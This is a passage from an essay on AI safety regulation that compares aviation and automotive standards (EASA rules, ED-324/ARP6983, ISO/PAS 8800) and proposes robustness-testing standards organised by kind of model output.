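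EASA has widened its scope in steps. Issue 2 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning but leaves large language models for later, according to its introduction. The rules EASA proposed in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07) cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative systems are to follow later (Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*).

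In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of its non-binding concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and systems that operate with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an essay on the opening chapters, reports that Issue 3 also covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks can be.

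The draft standard is much narrower. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the August 2025 draft, the first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers can't use it for functions above development assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, or above comparable levels for air traffic systems.

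| Kind of learning or model | EASA's proposed rules (2025) | EASA's proposed Issue 3 (2026) | Draft ED-324/ARP6983, first issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Covered | Covered | Covered up to level C, if the model no longer learns |
| Unsupervised | Covered | Covered as machine learning | Not covered |
| Reinforcement | Planned for later | Covered | Planned for the second issue |
| Generative | Planned for later | Language models covered, with limits | No separate provision |

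The first issue of ED-324 limits how a model learns, not its architecture. It would therefore exclude a generative language model trained on unlabelled text, but could cover a decision tree trained on labelled data. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, by contrast, includes the language model and excludes the tree.

The committee presents its restriction to supervised offline learning as a way to limit risk. Labelled data give the tester correct answers to compare with the model's outputs, and a model that no longer changes can't drift from its test results. A NASA report on evidence for aircraft components similarly focuses on static neural networks trained offline through supervised learning.

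Even this narrow standard is taking a long time. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee's target for publication has moved from June 2026 to 31 December. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a gap analysis for reinforcement learning with a target of June 2027.

### The evidence aviation asks for

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidance requires more than statistical tests. Developers need numerical bounds on how well a model generalises to new data, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour throughout the operational design domain. That is aviation's term for the conditions the model should handle, including rare conditions and unusual combinations.

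One method is to divide the domain into small boxes and check each for enough data and stable behaviour. EASA suggests this in its guidance, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). With ten intervals for each variable, three variables give 1,000 boxes, but ten variables give 10 billion. The method suits speeds and distances better than pixels or words, unless the developer can describe an image or text by a few attributes, such as brightness or length.

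EASA (2026) also advises aviation authorities to ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and how the operator will detect data drift after approval. The amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system.

Christensen and colleagues show how a developer can meet a very strict requirement without a perfect network. They used two simplified systems that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. A table contains the right advice for every point on a grid of distances, angles and other values, but full-size tables of this kind don't fit on current aircraft computers. A small neural network learns the table and gets at least 97% of it right. A second, compact table stores the correct advice for the remaining points, and the system checks this table before using the network. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combination is almost 1,000 times smaller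 than the original table.

The advice is correct at every grid point, but the check doesn't cover the values in between. The method also needs a correct answer for every point, and nobody has such answers for customer groups or chatbot replies.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation as evidence that regulators can set verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds for complex systems. But its main example, DO-178, is a standard for conventional software, which engineers can trace line by line to written requirements. Aviation needs a new standard for trained networks because engineers can't trace them this way.

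Clear limits on the kinds of learning covered are still useful, because an aircraft manufacturer can find out before starting a project whether a route to approval exists. However, they only postpone the work of closing the method gap. The aviation industry can wait because aircraft can keep flying with conventional software, but the AI Act's robustness requirement will apply to high-risk systems of nearly every type. The table also shows that rules and standards can differ within a sector. EASA's proposed rules cover unsupervised models, but the first issue of the standard meant to support compliance won't.

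### Road vehicles

The closest equivalent for cars is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists it alongside ED-324. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which requires less agreement than a full international standard. Its title covers AI in general rather than one kind of learning.

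ISO/PAS 8800 complements two older vehicle standards, ISO 26262 on faults in electronic systems and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault. For example, a camera system may miss a pedestrian in fog even though every component is working as designed. The carmaker derives the requirements for the model from what could go wrong with the vehicle. This is a sensible way to choose perturbations and thresholds, but it doesn't by itself provide a measurement for every type of output.

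### What all types can share

Tamponi and colleagues propose layers divided by sector, but many of the gaps in methods depend on the kind of output a model produces. For example, there is no correct way to group customers, whether a shop or a hospital is doing it. If each sector wrote its own standard from scratch, each would have to solve that problem again.

A better middle layer would contain methods for each kind of output, such as labels, groups, text, images and actions. The JRC brief allows for rules of this kind, and Bisconti and Galisai suggest that horizontal standards define properties to measure for functions such as classification and generation. This approach could also require far fewer documents. Five kinds of output and ten sectors would need 50 documents if each combination had its own, but only 16 with one general standard, five documents on methods and ten on sector thresholds.

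| Element | Common rule | Depends on the output | Depends on the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Describe it before testing | Little | Attributes and limits |
| Perturbation | Justify the choice and size of each change | Whether the right output should also change | Which changes occur, and how large they are |
| Robustness property | State it before testing | Same label, similar groups or right findings | Which errors matter most |
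| Measurement | Report the method and its uncertainty | Flip rate, adjusted Rand index or corrected judge | Which subgroups need separate results |
| Threshold | Set it in advance and justify it by the harm | Units | Value |

Reporting can be largely the same for every model type. A report should identify the model version, data, perturbations, number of repetitions and test date, and include failures as well as averages.

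The general standard can also require the whole confidence interval to lie on the passing side of the threshold, but it can't prescribe a single way to calculate that interval. For example, a tester who clusters 100 random samples of the same customers can't treat the results as 100 independent trials, because the samples overlap. A formal proof needs no interval for the region it covers, but the share of inputs with a proof does need one if the tester sampled the inputs from a larger population. In a test against attackers, the interval covers only attackers and goals like those in the test. The general standard should therefore require testers to state what their interval covers.

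The division also helps with the repository's legal status, because the common rules, the methods for each output and the sector thresholds change slowly enough to go into standards that the Commission can cite. The repository can then hold the material that goes out of date fastest, such as current attacks, sample prompts and benchmark versions.
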